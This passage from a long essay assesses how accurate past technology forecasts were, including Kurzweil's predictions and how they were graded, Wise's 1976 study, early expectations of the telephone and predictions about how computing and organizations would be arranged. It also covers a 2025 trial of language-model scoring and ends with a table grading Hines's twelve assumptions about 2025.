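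The highest and lowest scores cover different sets of predictions. Luu used Wikipedia's list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% claim. More than half of the list's entries are about 2019, so the 2020 assessment is a better comparison for Luu's 7%. If only predictions rated "true" count as correct, and not those rated "weakly true", the volunteers' figure falls from 24% to 12%, which is fairly close to Luu's.

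The gap between Kurzweil's score and the 2013 volunteers' is harder to explain away, because they graded the same part of the same book. His allowance for late predictions explains only a small part of it. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two, and counting these predictions adds only 8 percentage points to his score. The 30% rule would allow a ten-year forecast even longer, three years.

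How Kurzweil interpreted the wording matters more. One of his predictions for 2009 begins "Cables are disappearing" and adds that printers, displays and other components communicate by short-range wireless. He graded it correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading, and noted that he had not claimed the cables would already be gone. Luu graded it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

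Whether the prediction that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses counts as correct depends on how many users it requires. Kurzweil graded it correct because companies were selling such displays and some army units used them. Luu graded it wrong because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialized users in 2009 would not have been a change. The disagreement is again over whether a technology must only exist or be widely adopted, and Luu is right that a prediction has little value if it was already true when the forecaster made it.

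Some of Luu's grades seem too strict. Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution displays ranging in size "from rings and pins and credit cards" up to thin books. Wikipedia's version left out the displays and had people using computers of all four sizes. Luu marked that version wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. A reader in 1999 who concluded from this prediction that computers would get much smaller would have been right, but under Luu's rule it gets no more credit than a prediction that was wrong in every respect.

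Kurzweil graded his prediction that people would create most text by dictating it as "partially correct," while conceding that dictated text was not the majority. This doesn't affect his 86%, but it helps explain how he found only three wrong predictions in the whole list.

Splitting predictions also changed the scores. According to one participant in the 2013 assessment, two of the statements came from a single passage about roads. The participant marked the first false (intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel) and the second true (local roads would still be mostly conventional). The second statement would have been true even if nobody had built an intelligent road, but it counted as much toward Kurzweil's score as the first.

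Vague definitions let a forecaster claim success almost regardless of what happens. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the example of Kurzweil's claim in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If carrying a smartphone counts as the computer disappearing, that had already happened for many people in his audience, and he was predicting only that phones would get smaller, smarter and more popular.

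Andy Hines, the futurist who regraded Kahn and Wiener's list, called Kurzweil's self-assessment "essentially sound" in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*. But Hines had graded his own group's forecasts for 2025 in much the same way, rating 66% correct and 22% essentially correct when 2025 was still well over a decade away. Armstrong concluded in 2013 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own record. That seems a fair summary of the 2009 results, though less so of the 2019 ones.

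### Whether the record is fine

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. People often respond by asking how well past thinkers predicted the future, a response he associates with the economist Tyler Cowen. He tried to find out through the Arb project. He concludes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein put very little effort into their predictions, gave no probabilities and hardly any reasons, and still got between about a third and a half right. He calls the three together mediocre but far from hopeless.

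About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations came true, and the 2013 volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 about as many good grades as bad ones. Karnofsky takes these results to mean that past forecasters could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and that their real fault was overconfidence. If people guessing casually could do that well, he argues, forecasts about AI by people who weigh evidence and practice giving probabilities deserve more trust. He thinks these forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were no better than Asimov's.

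Luu accuses him of rounding up at every step, first by dropping near misses and then by counting "weakly true" as true. He also objects to some of the predictions that Arb scored as unambiguously right. One is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sports too predictable, which no outcome could have made false. Another is that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which only extends an existing trend. Since Arb itself describes most of the predictions as very vague, Luu argues that their hit rate is little evidence about precise forecasts.

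These are good objections to individual grades, but nobody can tell how far they would lower the total without regrading the whole set. The vagueness matters more for Karnofsky's argument, because an AI forecast with a date and a probability can fail in ways that a loose remark by Asimov could not.

Karnofsky relied on totals of all the grades in the 2020 assessment. Luu calls these totals meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He prefers to average the grades for each statement, with "true" as 1 and "false" as 5. When these averages are rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 statements come out as "true" and 32 as "false".

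The complaint about graders skipping statements has some merit for the 2013 grading. Luu counts only 506 grades for 172 statements, about three each, and only two people graded more than half of the list. The complaint has much less merit for 2020, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement and excluding the others hardly changed the totals.

Luu's rule is also very strict. If 29 of 34 volunteers grade a statement "true" and five grade it "false", the average is about 1.6 and the statement doesn't count as true. Other rules are more lenient. The median grade is "true" for 6 statements, and "true" is the most common grade for 14. But Luu's rule requires just as much agreement for a statement to count as false, and ten times as many statements counted as false as counted as true. However one combines the grades, the volunteers considered few of the 2019 predictions plainly true.

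Luu argues that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly the boring ones, in reply to the defense that his predictions were so bold that even a few hits are impressive. Kurzweil correctly predicted, for example, that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, a treatment for deafness already spreading in 1999, would be widely used. The volunteers' grades for his 2019 predictions fit Luu's argument. The statement they rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and the five statements they unanimously marked false all came from his predictions about virtual reality and remote presence.

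However, Luu's scoring has its own bias. He faults futurists for being too certain, but he excludes any prediction with "may" in it. A futurist who hedged the doubtful claims and stated only the safe ones firmly would score better under this rule, while one who hedged carefully but was bold in a few places would be scored only on the bold claims. The percentages therefore cover only the predictions these futurists stated flatly and don't measure how well they judged the rest.

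Luu also doubts that newer AI forecasts are better founded than the old books. His example is a report that Karnofsky relied on, which estimates the chance of AI transforming the world from how much computation that might need. Luu objects that the result depends heavily on how much cheaper computation will become, and that no hardware specialist chose that figure. The model gives a 34% chance if computation gets no cheaper and 88% if it becomes unlimited and free. Those are the two extremes, so they don't show that the answer would change much within a reasonable range of guesses. Luu is more convincing on the general point that stating a probability makes a forecast clearer but not more accurate, unless the probability comes from knowledge of the subject.

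Karnofsky's modest conclusion mostly holds up. Even with every ambiguous case counted as a miss, Arb's results are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can foresee anything 30 years ahead. But the idea he wanted to defend includes claims about both what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the world, and the three writers were noticeably worse at predicting effects on the world.

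### Scoring by language model

Scoring by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts, and few people will pay for that to check one author. In 2025 Spicer, of the organization Sage, tested whether a language model could extract and score the predictions instead. In the trial on Asimov's newspaper article, the model gave 7 of 10 shared predictions the same score as Arb. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which much stronger models have since replaced.

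Extraction was the less stable part. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. The newer o1 was more consistent, but it seems to have combined some of Asimov's space predictions that Arb had listed separately, such as a space station and a return to the moon. Two runs on the same text might therefore give an author different scores even if every prediction were graded correctly.

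Only ten predictions were shared, so the long-run rate of agreement with Arb could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Spicer did not ask the model to rate difficulty, a task he expected to be harder.

The model generally graded more harshly than Arb, so Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. He thought more examples could raise agreement to about 90%. That would make scoring much cheaper and more consistent, but it would not settle whose grading rules are right. A model trained on Luu's grades instead would presumably give Asimov a lower score.

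## Predictions of how people would use and be changed by technology

The three science-fiction writers whom Arb scored all predicted technology better than its effects on the economy and culture. The historian George Wise had found a similar gap almost half a century earlier. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), he compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Their predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than their predictions of technological change.

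### Wise's sample

*The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that Wise examined 1,556 published predictions of social, technological, economic and political change. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Stuart Armstrong who organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions.) By 1976 the predictions were between 36 and 86 years old. Fewer than half had been fulfilled or were "in the process of fulfilment". Because Wise counted the second group, a forecaster who expected something decades too soon could presumably still get credit.

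The gap between predictions of effects and predictions of technology is statistically significant, but it could still be small. If the 1,556 predictions were independent and half of them concerned effects, a gap of about 5 percentage points would be significant at the 5% level. Many of Wise's forecasters were probably repeating one another, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher. Arb's gap was 16 points.

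Predictions of a technology's effects should come true less often than predictions of the technology itself, because most effects depend on people adopting it. For example, if 50% of predicted technologies arrive and people use 70% of those as the forecaster expected, only 35% of the effect predictions come true.

Wang's *Technological predictions* collects press predictions from 1903 to 1970. One from 1938 was that a machine in the home would receive a newspaper by radio every morning. Radio experts thought that only "certain technical details" stood in the way. Even if they were right about the engineering, the prediction also depended on households wanting the machine enough to pay for it, and most people kept reading newspapers printed elsewhere.

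Wise found that predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. One that failed, from the middle of the period he studied, was about telephone operators. In *The History of the Telephone*, a popular history from 1910, Casson reported that engineers had built fully automatic switchboards but that few were in use. He concluded that good service would always need an expert between the switchboard and the public. Automatic exchanges later took over nearly all of that work. A forecaster who predicted moderate progress for every military technology on O'Hanlon's list would have done well, but that list covered only 20 years.

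Accuracy also differed by subject. It ranged from 18% to 78% across Wise's 18 areas, but this range may overstate the differences. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that the most accurate area, new materials, had 18 forecasts and the least accurate, housing, had 22. The average area had about 86 if all 1,556 predictions went into the 18 areas, and small samples produce extreme percentages more easily. The median area scored 45%, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%.

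Expertise made little difference to accuracy. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Armstrong, reporting the second result, says instead that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better than outsiders. He also cites a 1950 study by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, in which 26 experts in the social and natural sciences forecast 123 events. Expertise again helped only slightly.

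This counts against Luu's view that Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon failed because they didn't know their subjects well enough. Luu chose his well-informed forecasters from memory, while Wise could compare experts with other people across a large sample. Experts may have attempted harder predictions, though, so the comparison isn't decisive.

Some writers have done much better on social change than Wise's average. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* describes Paul Crabtree's 2007 review of *Anticipations*, a 1901 book by the English novelist H. G. Wells. Crabtree judged about 80% of its dozens of predictions at least partly right. In this and other books, Wells correctly predicted limited-access freeways and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington. Crabtree's standard is generous, and people still read Wells partly because he got so much right, so his score doesn't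 represent forecasters in general. Still, it is good evidence that people can foresee some social effects.

How accurate a prediction looks also depends on when it is scored. In a 1992 article in Elon University's collection of predictions, Tom Forester argued that the evidence did not support claims that computers and telecommunications would dramatically change economic and social life at home. Builders had put up several automated "homes of the future", and consumers had mostly ignored them. His verdict was fair in 1992, but many people now shop, bank and work from home, so someone scoring the same claims today would judge them less harshly. Wise waited at least 36 years before scoring predictions, so this is less of a problem for his study than for most.

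### What people expected of the telephone

Forecasts about a technology that already works make it easier to see how well people predict effects alone, because the forecasters no longer have to predict whether it will arrive. In "Foresight and Hindsight" (1977) and the book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who directed MIT's Research Program on Communications Policy, studied how people between 1876 and the Second World War had foreseen the telephone's social effects. He read the work of journalists, historians and sociologists, along with the plans of the people who built the system, and asked which forecasts were good, which went wrong and why.

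Some forecasters wrongly thought the telephone would defeat crime. Pool noted that these forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or law enforcement experts. The mistake is understandable because a telephone lets a shopkeeper call the police but also lets two burglars arrange to meet, and studying the device can't show which use will matter more.

Pool was more disturbed that historians, social scientists and journalists had made so few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects. Most of its effects on society would therefore count as false negatives for these professions.

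The best-known mistake about the telephone was underestimating its commercial value. In late 1876, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, refused to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg cites this refusal as one of several examples of people who failed to see how others would use an invention.

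Orton's mistake was expensive, but Western Union changed its mind after about a year. According to *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*, the company set up its own telephone business in December 1877, using inventions by Thomas Edison and others, when Bell's company had installed only 3,000 telephones.

### Concerts and news by wire

Many people in the 19th century expected the telephone to do what radio later did. American Heritage describes how Bell impressed the judges at the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia by having Hamlet's soliloquy recited over the line, not by holding a conversation. In the first telephone transmission from Boston to New York, an organist played "Yankee Doodle" to an audience. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing from the day's public entertainments in every city on Earth.

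This prediction about use came true in one city, Budapest, where the engineer Tivadar Puskás opened the Telefon Hírmondó ("Telephone Herald") in February 1893 with about 60 subscribers. It had more than 7,000 by 1899 and 15,000 by 1907. Subscribers got a pair of earphones and a printed schedule. The 1907 schedule began with the exact time at 9:00 in the morning, continued with stock prices, parliamentary reports, sport and military bands, and ended with the evening's opera. A buzzer loud enough to hear across a room announced urgent items. A year's subscription cost about as much as 10 kilograms of sugar.

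The service worked despite serious technical limits. Engineers had no vacuum-tube amplifiers until the 1910s, so the company hired announcers with especially loud voices, who shouted into the transmitters in turns of about ten minutes. Thomas Denison, an American who visited in 1901, found the spoken news highly satisfactory but the music less so, and he expected Americans to have the same service soon.

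Denison was wrong about how well the service would do in the United States. An American company acquired the rights in 1909, and investors chartered at least a dozen associated companies, but only two ever operated, one in Newark, New Jersey, from 1911 to 1912 and the other in Portland, Oregon, from 1912 to 1913. Both closed because of financial and technical problems. The Budapest service survived until the Second World War, but from December 1925 it mainly relayed a radio station.

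*Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of Clemson University lecture notes, makes the point that different societies can choose to use the same technology differently, which fits the difference between Budapest and Newark. A forecaster who understood telephones perfectly would still have needed to know about local prices, tastes and competitors. But the American companies had very little time to solve their problems, and radio broadcasting spread within a decade, so better management might have kept them running longer without changing the final result.

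Whether the prediction itself was right depends on how a scorer words it. "Someone will send concerts and news to homes by telephone" was true by 1893. "Most homes will get them that way" was false throughout the 20th century. "People will listen at home to performances in distant cities" was true once radio spread, and the forecasters were wrong only about the equipment. American Heritage calls one-way broadcasting by telephone a dead end, apart from minor services such as recorded weather reports and jokes. That was reasonable when people used telephones mostly for talking, but they now watch concerts on mobile phones. A post on ibiblio, an online library, recommends Pool's 1983 book but notes that the telephone has started changing again because of mobile phones.

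### Bell's telephone exchange

Bell also predicted that people would use the telephone for conversation, which became its main use. IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell* quotes what he wrote on 10 March 1876, the day of his first successful call, that "telegraph wires will be laid on to houses just like water or gas" and that friends would talk without leaving home. Water and gas flow one way, from a central works to each house, so the comparison fits the Budapest service better than it fits conversation. For friends to talk, the center would have to connect any house to any other.

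Two years later, Bell described such a center in an 1878 letter to British investors, which Casson quotes. He wrote that underground or overhead cables could connect "every man's house, office or factory with a central station" and so give each person direct communication with his neighbors. This structural prediction describes the telephone systems of the next century well.

Bell worded his prediction cautiously, calling the connections "possible" and the cables "conceivable". Mullins might well have left the passage out for that reason, while Kott and Perconti would have scored it as true. A study could therefore omit one of the most successful structural predictions about communications because of how it was worded.

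Bell's letter predicted that exchanges, which already existed on a small scale, would spread to whole cities. Casson calls the letter a "remarkable prophecy" and says that it was a fanciful dream at the time. The prediction was bold, but the earlier exchanges in Casson's own history make it look less remarkable. Before the telephone existed, Bridgeport and Pittsburgh had small exchanges that used telegraph equipment, and New York had one for lawyers only. In 1877 E. T. Holmes, who ran a burglar-alarm business in Boston, put six telephones on a shelf and connected them with his alarm wires. Farley dates the first commercial switchboard to January 1878, in New Haven, Connecticut, where it served 21 telephones on eight lines.

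Arithmetic also supported his prediction. Giving every pair of n telephones its own wire takes n(n − 1)/2 wires, so New Haven's 21 telephones would have needed 210. Casson calculates that 5,000 telephones would need 12,497,500, compared with 5,000 if each telephone has one wire to a switchboard. If thousands of people were going to want to call one another, some sort of exchange was almost inevitable. The prediction held up largely because of a firm constraint, as did O'Hanlon's forecast that the oceans would not become transparent.

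The constraint left open how many exchanges a city would have and how many companies would run them. By 1910 a business with more than 10,000 lines needed a second exchange, because no operator could reach across a larger board. In 1878 an assistant postmaster general tried to stop his colleague Theodore Vail from leaving for a telephone company. He warned, according to American Heritage, that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than there were then sewing-machine companies. His prediction was also structural, but it concerned the industry rather than the wiring, and no similar arithmetic could have shown whether he was right.

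The effect on jobs was even harder to predict from the design. The first exchanges employed boys, who swore at customers and played tricks with the wires. Managers replaced them with young women, and in 1902 the New York Telephone Company opened a school for operators that, by Casson's account, rejected more than 15,000 of its 17,000 applicants a year. Even a reader who believed all of Bell's letter would have had no reason to expect a large new occupation for women.

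The telephone is weak evidence that structural predictions are easier than predictions of use. A concert service also has a structure, with one sender and many listeners, and the Budapest company built its own one-way network to provide it. Bell both demonstrated the telephone as an entertainment and planned it as an exchange, so his case doesn't show that one kind of forecaster did better than another. He was also writing to people whose money would help build the system. Like NASA when it forecast space technology, and unlike journalists writing about crime, he could help make his prediction come true.

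### What Wise's result means for structural predictions

Wise's result is evidence against structural predictions only if the way people arrange a technology counts as one of its effects, because he did not test arrangement as a separate class.

The first reading has some support in the language of Pool's time. A 1970s report held by NIST, the US standards agency, quotes a definition of technology assessment, the study of a technology's consequences for society. The accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell wrote the definition for the National Science Foundation. It covers secondary effects on social, political, economic or environmental "values or institutions", so a change in the number of companies running an industry counts as an effect. Pool described his 1983 book as a retrospective technology assessment, which places it in the same tradition.

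Wise divided predictions into technological changes and the effects of those changes, and structural predictions seem to fall into both groups. "Telephones will connect through a central office" describes a technical system and would most naturally count as a technological change, while "A few large companies will run the telephones" describes an economic result and would most naturally count as an effect. His coding therefore gives some reason to doubt predictions about companies and governments, but no reason to think that predictions about the layout of machines do worse than other technology predictions. A single hit rate for structural predictions can't be worked out from his two groups.

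Some of Wise's gap may also exist because effects are hard to score. Pool warned, in a passage that American Heritage quotes, that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". If someone in 1900 had predicted that the telephone would let families move farther from the center of town, for example, a scorer would have to separate the telephone's influence from that of streetcars and automobiles, which is difficult even with hindsight.

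Unlike an effect prediction, a structural prediction can usually be scored without deciding what caused anything. For example, a scorer can simply check whether a city's telephones run through an exchange. But as with effect predictions, the outcome still depends on what people choose to buy and what companies find profitable. Anyone in Budapest in 1907 could have seen a working one-way network with 15,000 subscribers and reasonably expected other cities to build one.

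## Predictions of how computing and organizations would be arranged

No published study appears to have compared the hit rate of structural predictions with that of other kinds. Kott and Perconti sorted their military forecasts by technical field. Wise separated predictions of technological changes from predictions of their effects, and structural predictions fall into both groups. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases and the verdicts of later writers. These cases can show why a structural prediction succeeded or failed, but not how often such predictions succeed, because people mostly revisit the famous ones.

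### The computer utility

In a 1961 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might someday become a public utility like the telephone system. Subscribers would share a large machine and pay only for the capacity they used. Douglas Parkhill developed the idea in his 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*.

The case for the utility rested on costs. A person at a terminal spends most of the time reading and thinking, so an expensive computer wastes less time if it switches quickly among many people. Large machines also seemed better value. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, held that a computer's power grew with the square of its price. A machine with the power of 100 small ones would then cost only ten times as much as one of them, and companies that shared it would pay a tenth of what the same work would cost on small machines of their own.

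Several companies sold computer time over telephone lines in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Then microprocessors made small computers so cheap that Grosch's law stopped holding. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, reported that more than two million personal computers had been sold and that professionals had perhaps 70% of them. An office that wanted a spreadsheet in 1985 bought a machine and a program, so anyone judging the computer utility prediction that year would probably have called it wrong.

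In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet and charging by use. Within ten years cloud computing was a large industry, and McCarthy looked right. The argument about sharing had held up well, since capacity that one customer leaves idle can serve another. But a cloud data center gets its computing power from many thousands of fairly ordinary machines rather than one giant one, so the argument about size had not held up well, at least in its original form. The data center saves money on staff and electricity and by buying in bulk.

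The word "utility" fits less well because governments don't generally set cloud providers' prices or require them to serve everyone, as they did with telephone companies. Customers' own laptops and phones also do a lot of the computing.

In 1983, many people predicted that almost everyone who handled information in a corporation would have a terminal on the desk by about 1990. Scott Morton and Rockart thought this terminal would most probably be a personal computer that could reach large databases elsewhere but also store data and calculate for itself. The 1990 date was too early, but this mixed arrangement describes an office in 1995 or 2015 better than a pure utility or a set of isolated machines would. The prediction was also easier to make in 1983, because personal computers and networks were already on sale.

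### Fewer middle managers and stronger headquarters

In "Management in the 1980s," published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers and mathematical methods would change the structure of most corporations. Companies would need far fewer middle managers, and top executives would take back decisions they had delegated.

The reasoning was that middle managers mostly summarized reports from operations for the executives and turned the executives' plans into instructions. If computers could do much of this, companies would need fewer middle managers, and headquarters would have enough information to make more of the decisions.

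Five years later, in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, Leavitt (1963) looked 10 to 15 years ahead and still expected more information to collect in central places. Managers there would make bigger decisions, and there would be fewer small, scattered ones. He saw an early example in automated power plants, where a few operators already controlled a lot of important equipment.

By 1961, writers disagreed about whether information technology would centralize companies or decentralize them. The notes to *IT in the 1990s*, an article in MIT's management review, list works on centralization by Melvin Anshen and Ida Hoos from 1960 and a 1961 article by John Burlingame on information technology and decentralization. Because both predictions were in print, one of them was likely to seem correct whatever companies did.

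In the early 1980s, Scott Morton and Rockart made the first assessment of Leavitt and Whisler's predictions and found little published evidence for them. A few organizations had changed a little, but "No truly significant changes were observable."

Their explanation was that companies had used computers for the wrong jobs. The first systems automated accounting. Systems from the mid to late 1960s handled orders and controlled production. Both did existing paperwork faster, so nobody had a reason to reorganize the company. Only the newest systems let managers examine data without going through their staff. The explanation is sensible, but it also protects the prediction from being tested until the right kind of computer arrives.

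In the 1960s many corporate staff promoted the management information system, a single system that would give executives all the information they needed to run the company. Companies tried to build such systems. According to the historian Thomas Haigh, one so all-encompassing proved impossible to build at the time, though the idea survived. It appealed to the "systems men" who promoted it because they wanted executives to see them as more than clerical specialists, and the arrangement they predicted would make them important.

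By the early 1990s researchers had more to study, and their findings conflicted. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed studies in which computers had reduced the number of middle managers and others in which they had increased it. It proposed that the result depends on who controls both the computing and the organization's other decisions. Top managers with this control tend to use computers to cut middle management, while middle managers who have it tend to use computers to add to their own numbers.

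*Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 survey of 155 city governments, found the same pattern. Computing was associated with fewer middle managers in cities with centralized authority and with more in other cities. The survey can't establish cause, and city governments and manufacturers face different pressures. But if the pattern is real, it undermines the mechanism Leavitt and Whisler proposed, in which computers centralize companies, because the effect of computers in these cities depended on whether authority was already centralized.

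More recent writers have been kinder. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* calls the 1958 article "remarkably prescient" about management in the 1980s. The magazine had a reason to be generous, because it cites the article as a model for a new forecast that is also based on general principles. Many large companies did cut layers of management from the 1980s on, and executives got direct access to data. The article rates highly on these changes, but counts of middle managers across many organizations give a mixed result.

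### Markets in place of hierarchies

In "Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies" (1987), Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin predicted that information technology would move a growing share of business from hierarchies to markets. A company relies on a hierarchy when it makes a part itself and managers decide how many to produce, and on a market when it buys the part from whichever supplier makes the best offer.

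An outside supplier can often produce more cheaply than a company can in-house, because it serves many customers. But finding suppliers, comparing their offers and enforcing contracts usually costs the company more than giving orders to its own factory. Suppose a part costs $100 to make in-house plus $5 to coordinate, and $90 to buy plus $20 to coordinate. Making it is cheaper, at $105 against $110. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $102.50 and buying it costs $100, so the company should switch to buying.

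By the same arithmetic, the prediction applied to some products more than others. Markets would gain most where a product was easy to describe and the supplier didn't need equipment that only one customer could use. If a part was complicated and made to order, coordinating with a supplier might remain so expensive that the company would keep making the part itself.

Later tests mostly supported the predicted direction of change. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson, Malone and two colleagues found that industries investing more in information technology later had smaller firms on average. Malone was testing his own forecast, but Lorin Hitt reported a compatible result in 1999. Large American companies that used more information technology handled fewer stages of production themselves. Hitt also found that companies already handling fewer stages bought more of the technology, so the influence probably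 runs both ways.

Buying more from outside isn't quite the same as using a market, though. In 1993 Eric Clemons and colleagues predicted that companies would buy more, but from a few long-term partners, because computers also made close cooperation cheaper. The 1987 prediction might therefore look right if we measure how much a company buys, but wrong if we measure how freely it chooses among suppliers.

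Online platforms are even harder to classify. Uber doesn't treat most of its drivers as employees, which suggests a market, but its software sets fares and offers each trip to a particular driver, much as a manager would. Malone and his colleagues could hardly have anticipated this in 1987. They were right that coordination costs would fall, but platforms make it unclear whether they were right about how business would be organized as a result.

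### Adhocracy

In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler predicted that "adhocracy" would replace bureaucracy. People would form a temporary team to solve a problem, then move on to other teams. He reasoned that permanent departments with fixed chains of command handle routine work well but respond slowly to anything new, and that new problems were arriving faster and faster.

Leavitt had similarly expected in 1963 that companies would become more fluid and put less weight on permanent reporting lines. But he expected production to change its form less often than research departments and higher management. He thought that no single structure was best for every organization, and that managers should choose one to suit the work, the people and the tools.

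Leavitt's version has held up better. In 1979 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg classified organizations into five basic forms, of which one was adhocracy and two were bureaucracies. Today film crews, consultants and many programmers work in temporary teams, but most of the consultants and programmers still have a permanent employer with a hierarchy. Hospitals, supermarkets and tax offices have not reorganized around temporary projects.

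Leavitt's prediction that different parts of a company would take different forms was also easier to fulfill, since it would be false only if every part looked much the same. Toffler's claim that adhocracies would replace bureaucracy was bolder, but he gave no date and didn't specify how much work adhocracies would have to do to count as having replaced it, so anyone scoring the claim would have to choose both.

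### The browser as a platform

Microsoft executives made a much more specific prediction in memos they wrote between 1993 and 1995. In "The Internet Tidal Wave", from May 1995, Bill Gates warned that Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, could turn the operating system into a commodity. At about the same time, his colleague Ben Slivka wrote a memo called "The Web Is the Next Platform".

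People chose Windows largely because so many programs ran on it, and programmers wrote for Windows because so many people had it. If programmers wrote for the browser instead, their programs would run on any computer with a browser, and customers would have less reason to pay for Windows.

Netscape didn't benefit for long. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and had most of the browser market by the end of the 1990s. Office workers still mainly used programs written for Windows at that point, but over the next 15 years email, documents and much company software moved into the browser. By then smartphones had partly revived the older arrangement, because Apple and Google each ran a store for programs written for its own operating system.

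The mechanism the memos described was sound, and the browser did become a major platform on desktop computers. But the memos mostly give no dates, so we can't calculate a hit rate. Gates was also warning people who could act, and Microsoft's response helped delay the outcome he feared. Marking the prediction wrong in 2000 would partly penalize it for prompting that response.

Outsiders can read these memos largely because the US government sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly and used internal documents as evidence. Executives at other companies must have written many confident memos about platforms that never arrived, but few people have reason to look for them.

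### Twelve assumptions about 2025

In the 1990s the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines drew up 107 assumptions about the year 2025 for 18 large organizations, which had asked for their best guess rather than a range of possibilities. They called 83 of the assumptions highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so, and published the full list in *2025: Scenarios of US and Global Society Reshaped by Science and Technology* (1997).

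In 2009, Hines's *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* gave all 107 forecasts an interim grade. It rated 71 "on track", 24 "needs a boost", 8 "coming soon" and 4 "already happening". The scale had no grade for failed forecasts. "Needs a boost" meant that a forecast was still plausible but events were not moving towards it.

Hines compared his 66% "on track" figure with a study by Edward Cornish, which found that 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967 (68%) were right after 30 years. The figures are close, but Cornish was grading outcomes, while Hines was mostly grading his own expectations.

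More than a dozen fellow futurists also graded the list, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale, against 4.05 for Hines. The averages are hard to interpret because a forecast that was already happening scored 1, while one that was on track scored 4 or 5. Still, two of the biggest disagreements were over "managing our world" and "worldwide tensions", headings that covered global management and several forecasts about international institutions. Hines suspected that his colleagues were too caught up in current events.

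Hines wrote that a more accurate assessment would have to wait until 2025. The three authors don't seem to have published one, but many of the outcomes are easy to check. The table covers twelve assumptions that are fairly clearly about arrangement, meaning who would run something or whether one system would do the work of many. Another reader might choose or grade a few of them differently.

| Assumption about 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
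|---|---|---|
| One worldwide broadband network, based on fiber, with wireless links secondary | Already happening | Right, though wireless became more important than "secondary" suggests |
| Telecommunications and computing fuse completely | Already happening | Right |
| People carry and control their full medical history on a card or disk | On track | Wrong: clinics, insurers and health services keep most records |
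| One identity card holds medical, financial, school and job records | On track | Wrong: separate organizations still hold them |
| Tens of thousands of miles of highway communicate with vehicles | Needs a boost | Wrong: the electronics went mainly into cars and phones |
| Many highways, including parts of the US interstate system, become private | On track | Mostly wrong: states still run most of the system |
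| The multinational corporation is the dominant form of business | On track | Right for trade, though most businesses are small |
| Europe, East Asia and the Americas form the main economic blocs | On track | Partly right: no single bloc covers the Americas |
| A global currency is in use | On track | Wrong |
| New international law regulates migration and citizenship | On track | Wrong: national governments still decide |
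| Supranational government is prominent and effective | Needs a boost | Wrong |
| The United States has a national, universal health-care system | Needs a boost | Wrong |

Three of the twelve were right, one was partly right and eight were wrong. Of the seven that Hines considered on track in 2009, only one was right and one partly right. He was too harsh on at least one forecast. He thought the forecast of 8.4 billion people needed a boost because newer projections pointed to about 8 billion, but the 2025 figure was about 8.2 billion.

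The two clearest successes described changes that were well under way in the 1990s. The failed predictions about institutions shared a flaw in reasoning. For example, Hines admitted that there had been "not much positive progress" towards an international law of migration, but he rated the prediction on track because he expected it to become clear that separate national rules only move the problem elsewhere. That might make such a law useful, but it doesn't explain why any government would give up control of its borders.

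The prediction of a global currency shows how much wording can matter. Hines rated it on track because the euro was a step in that direction. The Philosophical Society of Washington's *The 2,033rd Meeting of the Society* (1994) reports that Coates, when he presented the assumptions that year, said there would "effectively be a global currency". Given the word "effectively", someone could count the US dollar, even in 1994.

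### Whether structural predictions last by being vague

A skeptic could attribute the good reputation of some structural predictions to vagueness and selective quotation rather than foresight. McCarthy didn't say when his prediction would come true, and Toffler gave no measure for judging his. By 1961, forecasters had predicted both centralization and decentralization, so later writers could quote whichever suited their own decade. James Emery, a management professor, noticed early how safe this kind of forecasting was, writing in *The Impact of Information Technology on Organization* (1964) that being wrong was "not as great a danger as one might suppose" because information technology was developing so dramatically.

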